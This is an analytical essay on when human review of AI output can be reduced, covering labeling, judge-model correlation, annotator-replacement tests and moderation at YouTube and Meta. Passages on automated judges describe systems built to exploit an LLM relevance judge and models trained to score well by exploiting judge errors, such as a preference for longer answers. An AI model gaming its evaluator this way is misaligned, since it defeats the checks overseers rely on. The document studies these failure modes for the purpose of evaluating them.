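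The problem can arise without piece rates. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by Lu and Tomlin in which managers who receive a machine's forecast may put less effort into their own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who cares about both getting the task right and the effort it takes. The worker can do the task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking the result.

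In one illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker is 1.1 units better off handing it to the AI and not checking the output, since the effort saved outweighs the extra failures. The employer loses more from each failure and gains less from the saved effort, so it is 1.85 units worse off. A worker who is good at spotting the AI's mistakes would check its output, but for one who is bad at it, checking isn't worth the effort.

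The model also predicts sudden changes. For a given level of checking, each task the worker hands over brings the same gain or loss, so the worker hands over either everything or nothing. A slightly better AI can move the worker from nothing to everything, and a manager may then see unchecked output quickly replace careful manual work, although nobody has become lazier or more gullible.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how people respond to a better AI by hiring 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter was randomly assigned a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about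 75 percent of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The analysis excludes the first 12 applications, which were practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 29–30 seconds | 19 seconds |
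| Correct decisions | 72% | 75–76% | 74–75% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, a large and statistically clear difference, though they did not click on significantly more of the information. The evidence on decision quality is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5), and only the measure that accounts for recruiters' stated confidence is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The experiment is often cited as proof that a better AI leads to worse decisions, but these results are too weak to support that claim.

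The sleep metaphor in the title is also misleading, because recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had paid no attention and accepted every recommendation. Doing so would have made them right about 85 percent of the time, but they managed about 75 percent. They spent less time on each application, yet still overruled the AI on about a quarter of them, and were too often wrong to do so. Recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort, but were only roughly as accurate as that AI was by itself.

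People can also put in effort and check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in their checking but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed those defects. A bonus for effort would not have helped much here. (Coding agents that ask a person to approve each step raise a related problem, which belongs with code review.)

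### Reviewers who use a model themselves

A reviewer can also hand the work to a model without telling the employer, who then records the model's judgment as a human's. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West looked for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked workers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier trained to detect machine-written text. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

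That was in 2023, on a task that suits language models unusually well. More recent figures for written answers are similar. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, another such marketplace, said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Researchers have reduced the practice, but not ended it, by disabling copy and paste, showing the questions as images and telling people not to use AI. Workers are probably less tempted to use a model for a task that takes one click, since it would save them little time.

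The practice has reached the companies that build the models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, so a few dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

Reviewers' hidden use of a model does the most damage when the firm relies on them to measure that model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 3 percent of its decisions wrong, and people audit 1,000 decisions containing 30 errors. If a third of the auditors paste their items into the same model and copy its verdict, the audit finds about 20 errors. The firm then concludes that the error rate is 2 percent, and the estimate falls further as more auditors do this.

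Seeded errors are only a partial defence. A reviewer who pastes each item into a different model may well catch the planted mistakes and earn the bonuses. The firm then gets a second check, but it pays human wages for it and wrongly assumes that the check doesn't share the first model's blind spots.

### When nominal review should go

A firm loses little if it stops paying reviewers who catch almost nothing. In the earlier worked example, cutting the catch rate from 60 to 5 percent raises the break-even error rate to 10 percent for society and 50 percent for the firm. Hardly any firm would deploy a model with an error rate that high. Keeping the reviewer's signature can also do harm, because colleagues and customers who believe somebody has checked an item will be less careful themselves. Some reviewers also make good decisions worse, as the recruiters showed. The Wharton summary warns that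 requiring a person in the process without changing pay and accountability can create an "illusion of control".

Before dropping the review, though, the firm has to establish that it is nominal. A reviewer who never overrules the model is suspect if the model errs on 3 percent of items. If it errs on 0.1 percent, a careful reviewer may approve a thousand items in a row, since more than a third of batches that size contain no errors. The firm can use seeded errors to distinguish careful review from nominal review. If reviewers catch 30 of 60 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 37 and 63 percent, so the review is not nominal.

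*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for deciding which cases people should keep. Participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false, using any outside sources they liked. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements rated at 80 percent were true.

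The method needs one curve, which the researchers call a sufficient statistic: the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing each probability from the AI. The designer compares this share with the accuracy of simply accepting the AI's answer. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, accepting its answer would be right half the time, but people were right 62 percent of the time. At 81 percent, accepting its answer would be right 81 percent of the time, and people were right about 79 percent of the time. The two curves cross at probabilities of 33 and 69 percent. People should decide the cases in between, which are a little under half, and the AI should decide the rest.

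Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from about 1,500 participants and then tried out the resulting arrangements on about 2,000 others.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
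| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

People who decided every case did worse than the AI alone, even when they could see its probability. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

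Participants slacked off when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. But this reduced their accuracy only slightly. By the researchers' estimate, correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgment would have added 1.7 points, and getting them to give the AI's probability its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The participants were amateurs, and professionals may make different mistakes. Agarwal's earlier work found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own judgment.

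Some participants may have secretly used their own AI, though Agarwal and colleagues think this was rare. In the same survey by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of Prolific users said they frequently used AI on the platform. Participants in the experiment also slowed down when the experiment's AI had low confidence, which people copying from another model would have little reason to do.

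In an August 2026 version of the study, the researchers combined their curve with answers from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. By itself, the model got 86.4 percent of the statements right. The predicted accuracy was lower, at 83.0 percent, if people made every decision with its help. It was 86.7 percent if people received only the 13.9 percent of statements on which the model was least confident, a gain of 0.3 points over the model alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to those of the older GPT-4o in 2024. The model is probably also more accurate than its score, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed errors the researchers examined.

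The argument against universal review is strong for ordinary cases with a clear answer, and it gets stronger as models improve. It is weaker where some mistakes can matter far more than others, because the experiment counted every wrong answer equally. It also depends on models having calibrated confidence, which they may lack on contested content such as satire.

Selective automation also eases the contracting paradox. In the experiment, the AI's best guess was wrong 31 to 50 percent of the time in the cases sent to people. At a 40 percent error rate, the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 in the pay example is only 1.25 per correct item. The Wharton summary likewise recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

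Auditors still need to check a sample of the confident cases, since nobody else will look at them. Almost everything they read will be correct, so they face the original problem in full. But they may have a thousand items to check instead of a million, and at that scale a firm can afford to plant errors and pay people well for finding them.

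## What counts as good enough, tested on labeling

Less human review is adequate if there is evidence that the remaining pipeline meets a stated error limit, including on rare and severe cases. Even an excellent model needs this evidence. Checking a thousand cases where the model is confident is of little use unless the organisation has decided beforehand what result would justify cutting review. The limit applies to the whole pipeline, so a mediocre model can be good enough if people review the right cases.

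Chatrath and colleagues turn a similar idea into a procedure. The organisation defines a successful case and sets a target success rate. In an audit of patient records, success may mean citing the right evidence as well as reaching the right verdict. The organisation then runs the AI on one set of cases and picks the cheapest review rule that reaches the target, such as sending every verdict below a certain confidence to a clinician. It freezes the rule and tests it on new cases, because an organisation that tried fifty confidence cut-offs could easily pick one that reached the target by luck. The organisation can also limit severe losses, for instance by capping the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases.

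The procedure lets the organisation choose the target. The target in the case study was 76 percent, so a pipeline could qualify while getting almost a quarter of its audits wrong.

### Agreement, averages and benchmarks

Claims that a model can replace reviewers often rest on proxies, such as agreement with human labels, which is only as good a measure as the labels themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20 percent in many human preference datasets. If a fifth of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong at random, a perfect checker agrees with 80 percent of them. A second labeler with the same error rate agrees with only 68 percent (64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong). A checker that learned the labelers' habitual mistakes could score higher than the perfect one. In the earlier example of the two medicines,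 a model that shared the labelers' preference for reassurance would score very well.

Preference questions often have no true label. If 70 percent of careful people would prefer answer A, two careful people agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who flips a coin agrees with either of them half the time. A company that compares labelers with an expert would need roughly 300 such items per labeler to tell careful work from coin-flipping. Liu and colleagues propose checking instead whether labelers are consistent with themselves, which can take fewer items. That may help with people, but it is a poor test of a model, because a model that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

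A better average than human reviewers is stronger evidence, but it can hide the errors that matter most. The figures in this table are invented:

| Type of post | Posts | Human errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in a widely spoken language | 94,900 | 2,847 (3%) | 1,898 (2%) |
| Ordinary, in a less common language | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 500 (10%) |
| Credible threats of violence | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
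| Total | 100,000 | 3,057 (3.1%) | 2,438 (2.4%) |

The model makes 20 percent fewer errors overall than the humans, but it does far worse in the less common language and misses four times as many threats. If an ordinary error costs $20 and a missed threat costs $10,000, the humans' errors cost about $161,000 and the model's about $448,000. A random audit of 1,000 posts would contain one threat on average, so it would probably make the model look better. Meta's claim that its systems make fewer mistakes than people is also about average performance.

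Benchmark scores are a less direct measure of how well a model does the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the results. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks don't represent all work, but an organisation considering cutting human review could run the same kind of test on its own tasks.

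### Proving that errors are rare

If the true error rate is p, an audit of n random items finds no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. The required audit size is therefore about three divided by the acceptable error rate. This was manageable for limits of a few percent, but it becomes very large for rare errors.

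Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 items without an error. A platform showing this separately for each of 80 languages would need 2.4 million items. With two readers per item, at the 50 cents per review used earlier, the cost would rise from $30,000 to $2.4 million.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because good pipelines often fail a test this strict. A pipeline with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 items without an error. Allowing one error makes the test fairer but raises the number of items to about 47,000. Auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 60 percent of them, an audit that finds no errors has to cover 50,000 items instead of 30,000.

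Auditing only the dangerous category requires few examples, but they can be hard to find. If one post in 1,000 contains a credible threat, a platform that wants fewer than one missed threat per 10,000 posts has to catch more than 90 percent of threats. A test on thirty threats would be enough to show this if the checker caught them all. But the platform has to find those thirty without relying on the checker, and a random sample would need about 30,000 posts to contain them. Using user reports, old cases and planted examples means reviewing fewer posts, but the result then holds only for threats that resemble them.

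A defender of automation could fairly reply that hardly anyone has held human reviewers to this standard. An organisation that can't prove a 1 in 10,000 error rate for the model probably can't prove it for its staff either. The sensible comparison is between the model and the existing pipeline on the same cases. If the sample is too small to show which is better on severe cases, people can keep reviewing those. This takes little staff time because there are few severe cases, but it requires a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the model's own confidence.

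### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second model seems to bring such low error rates within reach, but it adds little where it shares the first one's blind spots.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges err together. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together. The ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

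n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, a little under five, however many judges a company adds. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

A modest correlation does more damage when each checker is good. If two checkers each miss a share m of violations, both miss a share m² + ρ × m × (1 − m). Applying a correlation of 0.21 for illustration gives these results:

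| Missed by each checker | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, at a correlation of 0.21 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.22% | 22 |

A company that multiplied two miss rates of 1 percent would therefore expect one escaped violation in 10,000 and get 22.

Buying the second checker from another vendor helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the study by Kim and colleagues that Song cites, found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so the result does not simply reflect agreement on correct answers. Errors were also more strongly correlated among accurate models, which limits the benefit of switching vendors because those are the models a company would want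 to use.

Changing the kind of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper, faster judge built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, so passing cases from Jev to a language model gained little. A second decision model from another vendor also shared errors with the language models on six of seven panels. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but the data can't distinguish that from common training or an overly literal reading of the rules.

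Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. People usually have to supply those examples.

### How models took over preference labels

Labeling was one of the first kinds of human review that AI developers handed to models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

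In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels about harmfulness with the choices of a model, which compared two answers against a written principle and picked the less harmful one. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF*, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. On a summarisation task, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71 percent of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73 percent of the time. They were evenly split between the two trained models. The AI labels cost about a tenth as much as the human ones.

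Social scientists found an even larger price difference. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT classify tweets and news articles by topic, stance and other features. Its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly one-thirtieth of the human price. The study measured accuracy against the labels of trained assistants, so it left open whether ChatGPT could replace those assistants.

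These studies made a strong case for AI labels on average. But errors in training labels differ from errors in moderation, because some of them cancel out. The usual reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and predicts that a labeler will choose the first with probability

e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If 70 percent of labelers prefer the better of two answers, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.85. Liu and colleagues describe careless labelers as flipping a coin on some items. If this happens on a fifth of the items, the observed preference falls to 66 percent and the gap to 0.66. The better answer still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise. If a model judge picks the worse answer 60 percent of the time because it is longer, the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher, and collecting more labels from that judge only makes the wrong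 estimate more precise.

The same reasoning applies to voting. If three labelers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time is more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their vote. Running the model three times adds little if it repeats its mistakes. People share prejudices too, so real votes improve accuracy by less than this, and three labelers cost three times as much as one.

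### Tests for replacing annotators

Researchers have since developed formal tests for when a model may replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses several people who have labeled the same items. The tester leaves out each person in turn and compares that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, whichever is closer to the others' labels gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The model wins against that person if the tester can show statistically that the person's lead is smaller than a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. Under this test, a model can replace the annotators if it wins against at least half of them.

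Suppose the margin is 0.1, and a person gets a point on 90 percent of items while a model gets one on 84 percent. The gap of six percentage points is within the margin, so the model wins the comparison given enough items. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every person it is compared with. That is defensible when labels are expensive and errors are mild, since the break-even rule also accepts extra errors in return for savings. But the margin is a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for those savings, and somebody should justify it for each use.

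Large labeling projects rarely have the same people label everything. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing a panel of human labels for each item and replacing one of them with the model's. The model passes, which supports using it in place of a human labeler, if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human panels. Across 18 models, five prompting methods and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the combinations. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model's success on one labeling job is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

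The test often needs only about 100 items, so it is cheap enough to run before any decision to cut annotators. Passing it does not show that the model is adequate, though. Even if the model got all 100 items right, its error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and the sample would probably contain no rare and severe cases. Both tests use agreement among people as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the annotators share.

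Information-retrieval researchers, who study search engines, have argued for several years about whether models can replace human judges. To compare search engines, they need judgments of whether each document is relevant to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared human and model judgments for 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Both kinds of judgment ranked the systems in much the same order, and judgments people made with the model's help produced a ranking no closer to the fully human one. The study concluded that model judgments could replace human ones for this purpose.

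Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. To show how easily a team could exploit an automated judge, they submitted a system designed to do so, and it received an artificially high score. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, added that an evaluation can't measure performance better than that of the model it uses as the standard. When a search engine is right and the model is wrong, the evaluation counts the search engine's correct result as a mistake.

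Both sides can be right because they are talking about different uses. A model judge may rank existing search engines well when none of them was built to score well with it. Once developers use its judgments to improve their systems, those systems can score higher by exploiting its mistakes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback always carries this risk because it trains a model to score well with the judge. A high correlation with human judgments on ordinary answers is therefore weaker evidence that a judge is good enough for training than that it is good enough for a one-off comparison.

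### Choosing between research proposals

Some judgments have no answer to look up, even later. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic and other developers may want to automate such research if AI advances faster than people can study its risks. A model that chose the projects would be doing a senior reviewer's job.

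Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements before revising their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

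To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The researchers agreed with the labels on 77 percent of the pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent, which is barely better than guessing given a margin of error of about ten points. No other model clearly beat chance.

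Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, but that is only about three pairs.

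The comparison is less favourable to people than it looks. Before discussion, and counting preferences held at any level of confidence, a researcher's preference matched those of others only 53 percent of the time, close to a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68 percent for strongly confident preferences after discussion, and was higher still for pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgments. A co-author replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

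If a laboratory's reviewers skim proposals alone, these results give little reason to think Fable 5 would choose worse. If they discuss proposals and speak up only when they are sure, the laboratory would probably lose something by replacing them. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. On 92 pairs, a score between about 40 and 60 percent is consistent with guessing, so small differences between models mean little.

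Models do much better at research decisions when an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt's score with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The statistical uncertainty is wide, but the model is ahead even at the low end of the range.

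The model is already better than the experts at designing experiments, a skill that a laboratory can measure. But a laboratory can hardly measure how well the model chooses which safety problems deserve attention, and the little evidence available is poor. The result on experiment design therefore doesn't justify removing human review from the choice of problems, because the benchmark doesn't test that skill.

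### Whom employers still pay to label

Employers have already laid off general labelers. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 generalists, about a third of its data-annotation team. The company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the answers of Google's AI products, had dismissed more than 200 people. Internal documents seen by WIRED indicated that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Some workers, however, linked the dismissals to a dispute over pay and conditions.

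Neither case shows that the companies had tested whether the remaining review was adequate. xAI's announcement suggests that the company wanted different things labeled, since it planned to hire far more specialists than it had before.

Demand for such specialists has grown quickly. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $85 an hour on average. In 2026 Meta reassigned some of its own engineers to labeling. Engineers cost many times as much per hour as general annotators, so this makes economic sense only if the engineers catch errors that cheaper labelers and existing models miss.

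The economics of review explain why both trends can happen together. When a general labeler and a model catch the same errors, the labeler adds little and the model is far cheaper. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes are in subjects that only a specialist can judge, such as a flawed proof or a dangerous drug interaction. Total spending on human labels can therefore rise while most of the original labelers lose their work. The specialists will tend to cover the fields where developers want better models, which leaves fewer people who could notice the model failing in the less common languages in the table above.

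## Content moderation, where users bear the cost of errors

A moderation mistake usually harms someone outside the company immediately, whereas a labeler's mistake does harm later, through the model trained on it. A creator loses a video, or a teenager sees a post that encourages self-harm, while the platform may lose nothing it can measure. The firm's break-even error rate is therefore likely to differ widely from society's. Platforms have cut human review twice, first because of the pandemic and then by choice, so there is some evidence about the consequences.

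### When the reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home to protect them from COVID-19 and relied more on software, though neither company had concluded that the software was good enough to take over. That makes the episode a natural experiment, but a rough one, because the pandemic probably also changed what people posted.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove videos that nobody had checked, accepting that some of them would be harmless. It could instead have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

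| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The appeal numbers come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the removal numbers come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. TheWrap gives a lower figure of 5.6 million removals for the first quarter. The first quarter was also a low starting point. YouTube had removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so removals rose only 27 percent over a full year.

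Creators appealed slightly less than 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their chance of winning doubled, most likely because more of the removals were wrong. The true increase in errors may have been larger. YouTube mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, when no person had reviewed the video, and creators who faced no penalty had less reason to appeal.

YouTube accepted the most mistaken removals in the categories where it most feared harmful videos. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Reviewers normally clear millions of videos each quarter that the software has flagged by mistake, and many of the extra removals were probably such videos.

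In September 2020 YouTube said it was bringing human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, according to MyJoyOnline. Benzinga's *YouTube finds machines really suck at moderating content* reports that he also said people made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. But Mohan defended the software's speed. More than half of the removed videos had no views, and over 80 percent had fewer than ten.

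Facebook's numbers moved in both directions:

| Items Facebook acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, on Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, on Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, on Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, on Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.48 million | 1.0 million |

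The figures come from the company's own reports and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen (2020), attributed the rise in hate-speech removals to better and wider automation, and the falls in the two Instagram categories to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and child exploitation, and it told the remaining reviewers to handle the most harmful posts first. The counts recovered in the following quarter. Some reviewers had returned by then, but Rosen (2020) noted in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that detection software had also improved, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was due to people.

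Facebook also lost much of its ability to detect its own errors. It could not calculate the prevalence of violent content or adult nudity for the quarter, and it could not always offer appeals, which fell to almost nothing in every category. So the company had the least information about its error rate when that rate was most likely to have changed. Part of the cut outlasted the emergency, and three years later Facebook still did not fully review everything users flagged, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

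Moderation software in 2020 consisted mainly of classifiers that had learned patterns from past decisions. Today's language models can apply a written policy to a post they have never seen, so YouTube's reversal rate doesn't show how often these models err. The loss of measurement and appeals is more relevant today because it resulted from the absence of human reviewers, and better software would not have prevented it.

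### Meta's move to language models

Meta began its recent change of course in January 2025, when it stopped using software to scan for every kind of violation. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the scanning had caused "too many mistakes". Meta gave language models the narrower job of removing posts from the human review queue when the model predicted with high confidence that they broke no rule. By May, Meta was reporting that the models had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025).

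Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a test in which language models detected celebrity impersonation better than both the existing software and human reviewers. Meta said it would move to such models over the next few years and use less human review wherever they could do the work. In March 2026 it added the condition that it would deploy the new systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", and said it would then rely less on outside vendors. One of these vendors is the consulting firm Accenture, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

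Three months later the Financial Times reported that models were handling half of human review requests and that Meta wanted them to handle more than 90 percent for some content types by the end of the year. The savings would run to billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says Meta reached the 50 percent mark in 2025, while heise online says only that Meta had already reached it. If The Decoder is right, half the requests had moved to models before Meta publicly said what the models would have to achieve first. Meta may still have applied its own test by comparing models with reviewers one content type at a time, but outsiders would need the results for each type to know.

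Several later accounts applied the 90 percent too broadly. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) applies it to all of Meta's content moderation, and Social Media Today (2026) also doesn't mention that it covers only some content types. The figure is also not a share of staff. If 90 of every 100 requests are easy and take a reviewer 20 seconds each, while the other ten take three minutes each, giving all the easy ones to a model removes 90 percent of the requests but only half of the working time.

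During this shift, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own new model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model don't carry over to another, even if both apply the same policy. Meta may have repeated its tests, but its condition of consistently better performance makes sense only if it tested the new model on each content type.

The condition also sets a fairly low bar, because the current methods that a system has to beat may be poor. In January 2020, before the pandemic disrupted review, the communication scholar Caitlin Carlson and a colleague published a test in which they reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Moderators took down only about half, according to Gizmodo. Some of the disagreement may have been about the rules, but human review at Facebook was clearly not a high standard to beat.

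### What Meta's tests and its employees can show

In November 2026, after employees complained to the Guardian, Meta repeated the averages it had given the Financial Times, which were that the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. These gains are modest. In late 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong. If reviewers had the same error rate in the tests, 13 percent fewer mistakes would mean 87 wrong removals per thousand instead of 100. If reviewers found 600 of every thousand violations, the models would find 660.

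An average like this can hide large differences. In the tests Meta described in March, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If those tests are comparable with the later ones, other categories must have improved by less than 13 percent, and some may have got worse. Meta did not break the average down by language or severity in its statement to the Guardian.

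The employees said the systems had missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts as a result. They also described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were reduced to half or two-thirds of their former staff, whereas *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they shrank by half or two-thirds. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

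Employees cannot estimate an error rate from the cases people bring them, because people bring only the failures. They also have an interest in opposing job cuts, just as Meta does in defending its spending on AI. But employees are well placed to know whether the company still has a team that can fix mistakes, which no test of a model's decisions would reveal.

Both sides could therefore be right. Suppose reviewers decide a million cases and get 5 percent wrong, and the company corrects 40 percent of those errors after complaints. That leaves 30,000 uncorrected errors. A model that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes would make 43,500, but if the smaller teams correct only 10 percent of them, about 39,000 remain. Users would then face 30 percent more uncorrected errors, even though the initial decisions had improved. These correction rates are invented, and nobody outside Meta knows the real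 ones.

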